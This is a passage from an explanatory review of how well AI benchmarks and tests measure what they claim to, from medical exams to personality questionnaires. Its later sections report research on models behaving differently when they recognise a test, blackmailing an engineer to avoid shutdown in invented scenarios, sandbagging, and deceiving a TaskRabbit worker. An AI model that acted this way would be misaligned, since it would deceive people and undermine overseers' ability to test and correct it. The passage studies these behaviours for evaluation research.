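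However, their new numbers are often as convenient as the old ones. In a problem from a related contest, they replaced a 4 with values chosen from 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, which all have whole-number square roots. This is a good test of whether a model can solve a familiar problem with different values, but it doesn't test awkward or very large numbers. To make claims about those, a benchmark maker would have to group problems by the size of their numbers and sample from every group. That isn't necessary for a claim only that a model is good at AIME problems, because tidy numbers are typical of those problems.

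### Medical exams and clinical skill

Convenience sampling has higher stakes in medicine. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most popular was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, which diagnosis is most likely.

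The medical licensing exam measures whether candidates have the basic knowledge they need before treating patients, and examiners have refined it over decades by observing how people perform on it and afterwards. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that a pass means the same for a language model. A human candidate who knows the textbook treatment for pneumonia has usually also met patients with pneumonia, but a model may know it only from text.

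One study compared the content of MedQA with real doctors' notes from a large academic hospital, using a standard catalogue of medical concepts. It also sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation, such as making a diagnosis or managing a treatment. MedQA covered a range of situations but had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its patient descriptions also contained far fewer medical concepts than the notes did, because exam writers include only what a candidate needs to answer the question. MedQA therefore does little to test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts from a messy record, which is a large part of clinical work.

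Alaa and colleagues then checked whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases. They matched each question to ten patient records in which the doctor's plan mentioned the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 71% of the MedQA questions right but only 28% of the real cases. Meta's Llama 3 got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases right. When GPT-4 had answered a question correctly, it still got only 29% of the matching cases right, so its exam answers were almost no use for predicting how it would do on those cases.

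Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest. The rankings of their seven models by each score are practically unrelated, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score without showing that it lacked the knowledge. The real cases came without answer options, and two cases that share a diagnosis may still differ greatly in difficulty. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a demonstration that hospitals can check benchmarks than as a measurement of any one model.

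The models in that experiment are now old, but a newer benchmark shows a similar gap. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure evidence-based clinical reasoning at three levels. Ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, correctly answered 97.5% to 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. They earned 29.2% to 65.8% of the available points on written scenarios that stated the clinical question and supplied the facts, and 18.2% to 44.7% on real laboratory reports, where they had to identify the problem themselves.

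A test of guideline knowledge would have put all ten models near the top and missed most of the differences between them. But weak clinical reasoning is not the only reason for the low scores at the other two levels. Zhao and colleagues warn that the levels also differ in format and scoring. When they asked two of the models for longer answers, the scores went up, since a longer answer has more chances to include something on the marking list. On the laboratory reports, the models earned on average 36.6% of the points for applying the evidence but only 16.5% of the points for finding it, which required them to name a source. Naming sources is arguably part of evidence-based reasoning as Zhao and colleagues define it, but it is mostly irrelevant to whether a model would treat patients correctly, because a doctor can follow a guideline without citing it.

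Multiple-choice questions also test an irrelevant skill, guessing from the options. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of exam questions in four ways to reduce this effect. They concluded that ordinary multiple-choice scores don't reliably reflect medical competence, even though they found little evidence of contamination. New questions in the same format would therefore not have solved the problem.

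Medicine is better placed than most fields to do this because it already has detailed catalogues of diseases, drugs and procedures. Alaa and colleagues suggest using hospital records to find out how common each one is among the patients a model would serve. They also want hospitals to test benchmarks on their own records and publish only the results, to protect patients' privacy. Some benchmark makers have started by listing clinical tasks. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, describe MedHELM, whose makers had clinicians check a list of 121 tasks ranging from supporting decisions to writing notes and answering patients. Even a good list doesn't settle how much each task should count. As McKinney and colleagues point out, a combined score can hide differences between tasks, so a model that writes excellent notes but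 gives poor treatment advice might still get a respectable average.

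## Do scores behave as a measure of an ability or trait should?

Averaging scores over several tasks is easier to defend if the tasks measure the same ability, and testers can check this from the results. For example, if writing notes and advising on treatment both depend on a general clinical ability, models that are good at one should usually be good at the other.

Suppose forty language models take two maths tests and two history tests, with these (invented) correlations between the scores:

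| | Algebra | Geometry | Ancient history | Modern history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | .80 | .49 | .49 |
| Geometry | .80 | 1 | .49 | .49 |
| Ancient history | .49 | .49 | 1 | .80 |
| Modern history | .49 | .49 | .80 | 1 |

The two maths tests correlate at .80, and so do the two history tests, which is evidence of convergent validity. The maths tests correlate at only .49 with the history tests, which is evidence of discriminant validity. If all the correlations were .80, the maths tests would converge just as well, but they might only be measuring how good a model is at taking tests.

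Even .49 is fairly high for subjects with so little in common. A likely reason is model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values inside a model that training adjusts). Larger models tend to do better at most things. If each test correlates .70 with size, size alone would make any two of them correlate .70 × .70 = .49. Removing the effect of size with the standard formula leaves a correlation of (.80 − .49) / (1 − .49) = .61 between the two maths tests, and 0 between maths and history. Among models of the same size, then, a model's maths score would not help predict its history score.

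### Separating ability from size

Real tables are larger and messier, so psychologists usually analyse them with a latent factor model. This assumes that a few unobserved abilities, called factors, produce the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic version as

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's test scores, f is the list of its abilities, L contains the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each ability), and e is the error specific to each test. An algebra score might be 0.9 times maths ability, plus 0.1 times historical knowledge, plus error. In an exploratory analysis, a computer chooses all the loadings to reproduce the observed correlations between tests as closely as possible, and the researcher then tries to interpret the factors. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher first decides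 which tests depend on which abilities, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the remaining loadings can still reproduce the correlations well.

Factor models work well for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count. When larger language models score higher on nearly every test, the analysis may produce one large factor that affects every test, which a researcher could easily mistake for general intelligence. Kearns suspects this happened to Ilić and Gignac, who in 2024 reported an "Artificial General Ability" that accounted for about 66% of the variation in 591 language models' scores. They had first tried grouping the tests by abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit, which is a reason for caution about borrowing the theory unchanged.

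Computer scientists have approached the problem with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or from the computation used to train it. For benchmarks, the formula is usually an S-shaped curve, because small models can only guess, larger ones improve quickly, and the best are already close to the maximum score. Observational scaling laws, a newer kind, replace size with a few summary scores. Researchers calculate these from benchmark results by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the next most variable, and so on. This method has no error term, so it treats marks lost for an unusual answer format as a difference in ability.

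Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Written out in full for a language model with n parameters, it says

f = w log n + ε

x = Lf + e

In the first line, size affects each ability by an amount w, as in a scaling law. In the second, ability affects the scores with some error, as in a factor model. Kearns condenses both into one line, B = L[w log n] + E, where B holds all the models' scores. This omits the ε, which is important because without it any two models of the same size would have exactly the same abilities.

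Kearns first allows for the S-shaped curve by converting each score with the formula log[(score − c) / (1 − score)], where c is the score that guessing would earn, and adjusting the result for the task's difficulty and steepness. On a true-or-false task, where c is 0.5, a rise from 75% to 78% adds 0.24 before that adjustment, and a rise from 95% to 98% adds 0.98. A three-point rise therefore counts about four times as much near the top, where it is harder to achieve.

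Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that closed to new entries in March 2025. The correlations between tasks averaged .64, and .48 after Kearns removed the effect of parameter count. The scores evidently have a good deal in common that parameter count does not explain, although differences in the amount of training could explain some of it.

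| Statistical model | Includes size | Uses the curve | Share of common variation in the two largest factors | Fit error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72% and 16% | .088 |
| Factor model with curve | No | Yes | 41% and 37% | .062 |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41% and 36% | .068 |

Kearns concludes that the 72% factor was a stand-in for size and that including size in the analysis revealed this. The middle row of the table makes that conclusion doubtful, because adding the curve breaks up the large factor just as thoroughly without any information about size. The large factor seems to have come mainly from assuming that scores rise in a straight line with ability. The structured model also fits slightly worse than the middle one, though it does better on two measures that weigh fit against complexity.

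To compare the structured model with scaling laws, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated the language models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to estimate how it depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model was more accurate than size alone on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that results on other tasks predict a new one better than size does. Its advantage over observational scaling laws is much less certain. It was more accurate on only 12 of the 19 tasks, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of the gap between the averages came from a single task.

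Many entries on such a leaderboard are also slightly altered copies of one another, which weakens the evidence. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier set of 3,862 entries to 591, partly for this reason, whereas Kearns left out only the 181 entries with incomplete results.

Kearns's three main factors make some sense. One affects simple counting and parsing tasks and rises early as models get larger, another affects tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the last affects tasks with many steps and appears mostly in the largest models. But Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing the results, and calls for confirmatory studies on a wider range of benchmarks. Until those studies are done, the factors usefully summarise 19 tasks but only suggest what abilities language models have.

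### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers have also given language models personality questionnaires and compared their average scores with people's. This comparison assumes measurement invariance, meaning that scores relate to the trait in the same way in both groups.

Suppose people's answers to an anxiety question, on a scale from 1 to 5, follow the rule 1 + 0.5 × anxiety level. A language model that has learned to be agreeable might follow the rule 2 + 0.5 × anxiety level. If a person and the model both had an anxiety level of 2, the person would answer 2 and the model would answer 3. A researcher who applied the human rule to the model's answer would estimate its anxiety level as 4 instead of 2.

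Psychologists distinguish several levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same questions to cluster together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires the same slope, here 0.5. Scalar invariance requires the same starting point too, and the example fails at this level because one rule starts at 1 and the other at 2. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), researchers cannot interpret a difference between human and model averages without scalar invariance or, for agree–disagree scales, its equivalent, threshold invariance. Threshold invariance requires the same amount of the trait to move a respondent from "agree" to "strongly agree" in both groups.

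An early study did not get as far as testing this. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and about 400 times each to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality traits, such as extraversion and honesty-humility, with ten statements each. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale measures unpleasant traits, such as sadistic cruelty. To get some variety in the models' answers, the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

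GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark questionnaire had too little in common to justify factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, a confirmatory analysis of the six traits gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. The human data fitted only moderately well, but an exploratory analysis of them found mostly sensible groups of statements. In both models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreement means less of the trait. This factor apparently reflected how the statements were worded and had little to do with personality.

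GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its scores for honesty-humility rose with its scores for cruelty (a correlation of .40), whereas in people the two go in opposite directions (−.33). A reader who saw only the averages might have taken the high cruelty score as a warning. GPT-4's correlation was −.22, roughly as theory predicts, so a researcher who looked only at total scores might have concluded that the questionnaires were valid for that model.

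Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure the same traits in these models as in people, and that the models may not have such traits at all. The first conclusion is well supported for the three models they tested, which are now old. The second is weaker because the study treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from different individuals. If a psychologist gave one person the same questionnaire 400 times, the differences between the answers would be mostly noise and would not reveal the six traits, even if the questionnaire were valid. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Giving the questionnaires to many different models would be a better test.

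Like Salaudeen and colleagues, Lin argues that the evidence required depends on the claim. Someone who uses a model to sort interview transcripts by topic mainly needs to show that it agrees with human coders. Someone who describes a model as conscientious needs evidence that the questions measure a stable pattern of behaviour, and a comparison with human averages also requires invariance. Lin asks for the most evidence, including experiments that alter a model's internal processes, when researchers claim that those processes resemble human thought. Lin's workflow has six stages, from defining the claim to reporting its limits, and requires researchers to validate the questions before using them in an experiment.

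Some of this advice concerns what to call a trait. In people, conscientiousness includes effortful self-discipline, which a language model may not have. Lin suggests measuring something observable, such as how well a model organises its responses and follows instructions, and calling it "response-organization tendency" unless there is evidence that the human term applies.

Lin (2027) explains the reasoning behind the workflow in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*. In research on language models, a model's answer is often both a measurement and the result of an experiment, so it needs to meet the standards for both. For example, a researcher might give a model a personality questionnaire in English and Chinese to study the effect of culture. Even if the questionnaire is valid in both languages, the Chinese prompt might be shorter, and the difference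 in length could change the answers.

Popular questionnaires are also prone to contamination, because their questions and much discussion of them are on the web. A model may have learned which answers usually go together, so its answers can describe a coherent personality without reflecting how it behaves in other situations. Lin therefore advises researchers to reword the questions, put them into concrete scenarios, and compare several equivalent versions.

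If a model gave coherent answers only to the familiar wording, that would not prove contamination, because models can also be sensitive to wording they have never seen. Lin cites a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. A newly written questionnaire keeps models from relying on memorised items, but their answers may still depend on its wording. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale, for instance, appeared after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, and both models' answers to it still showed no usable structure.

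### Checking answers when nobody knows the right one

Economists have a similar problem when they try to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river. In a stated-preference survey, they describe a policy and its cost and ask whether people would vote for it. They have no market price to compare the answers with, so they check whether the answers change as they should. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these checks to language models.

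The best known of these tests is the scope test, under which a larger good should be worth at least as much as a smaller good it contains. Alexander and Kling's survey rates water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. One policy raises all water worse than Level 3 to Level 3, and another raises all water worse than Level 2 to Level 2. A river at Level 5 would improve to Level 3 under the first policy and to Level 2 under the second. A river already at Level 3 would improve only under the second. The Level 2 policy therefore achieves all the improvements of the Level 3 policy and adds others.

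If a model values the Level 3 policy at $800 a year and the Level 2 policy at $500, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing what either policy is worth. Alexander and Kling make the mistake clearer by asking the model to advise a household, since odd preferences might explain those answers from a person choosing for themselves but not from an adviser.

Six models voted yes or no on nine versions of the policy, at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and three household incomes. Each model voted ten times on each combination. A model's value for a policy was the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

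Two of the older models voted yes too often for the scope test to be useful. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when a household earning $75,000 would have had to pay $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. A model that accepts any price will rarely break a rule about which policy is worth more, so the scope test is informative only for models that respond to cost.

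Across all six models, only one comparison between the Level 2 and Level 3 policies went in the wrong direction, and that could have been due to chance. A version of the test based on area was harder. The full study region was about 25 times larger than the household's local area and included it, so improving the region should have been worth at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the region a lower value in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. All the models' values also changed as expected when income rose or the river was further away, where there was enough information to tell.

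Values that pass these tests can still be wrong. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of people who had taken the original survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. The human figures are uncertain too, but the gaps are large enough that it would matter to a household which figures are right. Some of the older models' answers also depended on how Alexander and Kling asked the question. When asked for the highest acceptable tax, Claude Haiku 4.5 typically named a figure between $575 and $1,650, although it had voted yes at $3,000 every time in the first round.

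As Alexander and Kling point out, a model could pass by following a simple rule, such as taking a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance. They also always listed "No" before "Yes", so a preference for the second option could explain why some models accepted every price. Scope tests are good at finding bad advice, and researchers could easily adapt them to other subjects. For example, a medical adviser should never rate a treatment below one that has the same benefits but more side effects. But passing shows only that a model's answers were consistent on the comparisons tested.

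### Consistent answers

Unreliable scores weaken all of this evidence by lowering the correlations. Lin gives the highest possible correlation between a test and any outside standard as the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of .40 therefore cannot correlate more than about .63 with a standard, even one that measures the same thing without error.

The uncertainty in a benchmark score comes partly from variation between runs of the model and partly from the choice of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.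 The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because a different set of questions might have given a different result. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark while it remains unclear which is better on similar questions in general.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages, provided its extra assumptions hold.

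Two tasks with the same average score can differ in how their scores vary. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%, one with questions about a table of penguins and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered individual questions more consistently from run to run on the penguin task, but their performance also varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore steady the average more on the penguin task than on the logic task.

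Some users need to know whether a model will get an easy task right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Prompts in the same family differ slightly in names, order or layout, and every model tried each prompt six times.

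Kelly and colleagues' main score penalises occasional mistakes heavily. For each prompt, they calculate the chance that four tries picked at random from the six would all be correct. This is 1 if the model got all six right, 1/3 if it got five right and 1/15 if four. They then multiply the figures for the four prompts in a family. A model that made one mistake in a family's 24 tries would have a single-try accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

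The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right and had a family score of 92.4%. On average, only about half of the shortfall in family scores came from inconsistent answers to the same prompt. The rest came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries.

GPT-6.2 Astra was very consistent across repeated tries at the same prompt. Its chance of getting all four tries right was 97.5%, almost the same as for a single try. Its family score was lower mainly because a family contains four prompts, and a wrong answer to any one of them fails the family.

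The models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced 11 failures. Human checkers had approved the family as four versions of one task, but that version was evidently harder for language models, so the family score partly measures the difficulty of the hardest version. The failures still matter, because a user can't know in advance which wording or picture will cause a failure. Repeating a prompt and taking the most common answer would not fix them.

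Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it, so none of these percentages estimates how often models fail at everyday tasks. They say the benchmark is not a fair sample of ordinary questions. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original prompts in the final families right, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed those that fewer than three of four people could solve. Each person tried a prompt only once, and nobody tried the variants, so there is no human family score to compare with the models' 85.8%.

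## Does behaviour in a test show how a model behaves in use?

A model that answers every version of a test question correctly may still behave differently once people rely on it. Suppose a bank gives a customer-service model 1,000 invented complaints, and the model never reveals another customer's details. The bank concludes that the model won't reveal such details to real customers either.

That conclusion depends on external validity and could be wrong for several reasons. Real customers may write longer and stranger messages than the testers did. The model may detect that the complaints are invented and behave more carefully than usual. Or its developer may have trained it on very similar complaints, so that it protects private details when handling complaints but still includes them in a summary for another department.

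### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results for six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met that standard, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

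A month earlier, two older models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had each averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If each task counted equally, one task could change a model's average by up to 9 points, so the tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at Epoch's work.

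The index also averages over different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

Epoch's percentages give the share of items on a marking list that a model's output satisfied, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output behind the 65%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark with easily marked answers would not reveal a mistake like this. Epoch found that the models it tested were weakest on open-ended work.

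Even when a test uses real work, its results depend on which tasks are sampled. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx's 206 tasks, which come from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced work a paying client would accept in only 15.8% of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation. A company choosing a model would learn more from a few dozen of its own tasks than from any of these rankings.

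### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it recognises a test, the test will make it look safer than it is.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 models whose parameters anyone can download. In the first, the models judged whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of .714, compared with .819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved its AUROC by .05 to .17, and a tenfold increase in size added about .07.

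But a model could do well at recognising tests just by detecting multiple-choice options or other features typical of benchmarks. To check this, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test items looked like casual chat. The best AUROC was now .622, and several models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than chance. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from .676 to .508, apparently because it had been classifying anything in benchmark format as a test.

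This affects what one can say about the model, but it should reassure testers only a little, because as long as safety tests keep their usual format, a model that reacts to that format could still behave differently in them than in use.

Nayan and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without added statements about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer. This fits the worry that models behave better in tests. However, they complied even less, at 12.2%, when told that the situation was real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious. The results show that framing changes behaviour, but not that the models behave better in tests than in use.

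Detecting these effects depended heavily on how the answers were marked. Only one of 140 comparisons between framings was statistically significant when a program looked for key words in the answers, but 21 were when another language model judged them.

Another experiment tested a single model on real and hypothetical versions of 2,587 tasks. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical versions, but clear compliance barely changed, and ambiguous answers made up most of the difference. A hypothetical request also differs from a test, since a model might reasonably discuss a hypothetical crime more freely than a real one.

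### Why one awareness rate is not enough

Nayan and colleagues found little agreement between their measures of evaluation awareness, which should agree if it is a single trait. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, and it was strongly negative (−.79): models that were better at telling test transcripts from ordinary ones tended to be worse at resisting the effects of framing. With about 35 models, a significance test would miss a true correlation of .3 more often than not, so some of the other measures may be weakly related. Still, the results do not support treating the measures as interchangeable. At least one measure is also unreliable. When the researchers reworded questions about whether a developer was overseeing the model, without changing their meaning, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate.

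Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly (an AUROC above .98), even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. Testers would therefore have found a great deal of test awareness with probes but none by asking the models.

Many developers count how often a model remarks, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) show in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* that the content of the remark matters. They chose 55 harmful requests that drew many such remarks from the open model Qwen3-32B and collected 500 responses to each. A second model sorted the responses by whether they described a test of ability ("can I follow instructions?") or a test of safety ("will I refuse?").

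| Remark about a test | Share of responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Test of ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Purpose not specified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Even among responses to the same request, Zhuang and Aranguri found that those mentioning a test of ability complied 32 percentage points more often than those mentioning a test of safety. Comparing responses to the same request controls for the possibility that some requests produce both more refusals and more remarks about safety.

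They then took responses with no such remark, replaced one sentence in the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) and let the model continue. A sentence about a test of the model's ability to refuse led to a refusal rate 21.9 points higher than a sentence about a test of following complex instructions. Ten of the 11 inserted sentences had the predicted effect, and a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same trend. This is good evidence that the wording of the chain of thought affects the answer, at least for these two models and a small set of requests chosen because they provoke such remarks.

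The table shows why an overall awareness rate is a poor guide to how far a test exaggerates safety. Suppose two models each mention a test in 20% of their responses, but the first always describes a test of ability and the second a test of safety. At the refusal rates in the table, the first would refuse 36.3% of requests and the second 43.7%, while a model that never mentioned a test would refuse 34.7%. If the remarks caused the extra refusals, the test would exaggerate the first model's caution by less than 2 percentage points and the second's by 9.

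The same difficulty affects attempts to suppress awareness by steering, which means altering a model's internal activations while it writes. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B away from awareness, it made fewer remarks about being tested, but the share that didn't specify the test's purpose rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. A developer who reports only that awareness fell by half leaves out which kinds of remark fell most. The rate also counts only what a model writes, so it can't rule out that the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

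### Training on the test

A test can lose its value even if the model never recognises it as a test. Researchers at Anthropic use invented dilemmas in which a model working for a company can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell to 15%. Training on examples that also contained ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

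Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues describe the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. After training on such dilemmas, its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Cronbach and Meehl's point about coaching applies here, since the training raised the test score without much improving the conduct the test was meant to measure.

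Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This matched the improvement on the blackmail-style tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Because the conversations were so unlike the tests, the model's low rate of misbehaviour is much better evidence of a general change in its behaviour.

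Two models can both misbehave in about 1% of test runs and still deserve quite different levels of trust. Nobody can tell which deserves more without knowing how the developer trained them. The audits help, but they are themselves tests, designed by Anthropic, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations the audits miss.

### The comparison with talking apes

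Others doubt that invented blackmail stories can show much about a model's tendencies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange.

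Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to weak controls. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. A model that simply follows instructions would also do this. In other experiments, researchers give a model conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, and treat its wavering as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way, without alarming anyone, if told to recommend one dessert and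 also told that another was better.

Their last complaint is about loaded terms such as "pretending" and "knowing". A model that can sort transcripts into tests and ordinary chats doesn't necessarily recognise its own situation, just as a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs can't detect whether its own computer is indoors. This is a fair objection to calling the first experiment by Nayan and colleagues a measure of awareness. It applies less to Zhuang and Aranguri, who studied a model's remarks about the request it was given and defined awareness as the presence of those remarks.

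One verified transcript shows that a model can produce blackmail under some conditions, and Summerfield and colleagues expect some researchers to reply that anecdotes are therefore good enough for studying worst cases. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only the pattern over many points can show which. That seems right for claims about tendencies, which people need to predict behaviour in use. Summerfield and colleagues concede that rapid progress in AI sometimes justifies publishing early results before every control is in place.

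Later studies meet several of their demands. Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose and ran the same harmless prompts twice to check for chance differences. Zhuang and Aranguri collected hundreds of responses to each request and compared the automatic sorting with sorting by people who couldn't see its results.

Summerfield and colleagues had also asked for explanations of where bad behaviour comes from, and Kutasov and colleagues went further towards providing one. They considered three explanations for the blackmail and concluded that safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour.

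That partly supports the suspicion that the model was playing a role in a story. If it was, the blackmail rate in a dramatic scenario is a poor estimate of the rate in an ordinary office. This is only partly reassuring, because a model with access to a company's email could do real harm while playing a role.

None of these later experiments measured how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The bank could get closer to an answer by having staff check a random sample of real conversations after launch and comparing the rate of leaks with the rate in its test.

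## What does questioning a model about its own conduct measure?

After each conversation, the bank could also ask the model whether it had revealed another customer's details, which would be much cheaper than paying staff to read the transcript. Researchers use the term "interrogation" for questioning a model about its own beliefs, goals or past answers in order to diagnose them.

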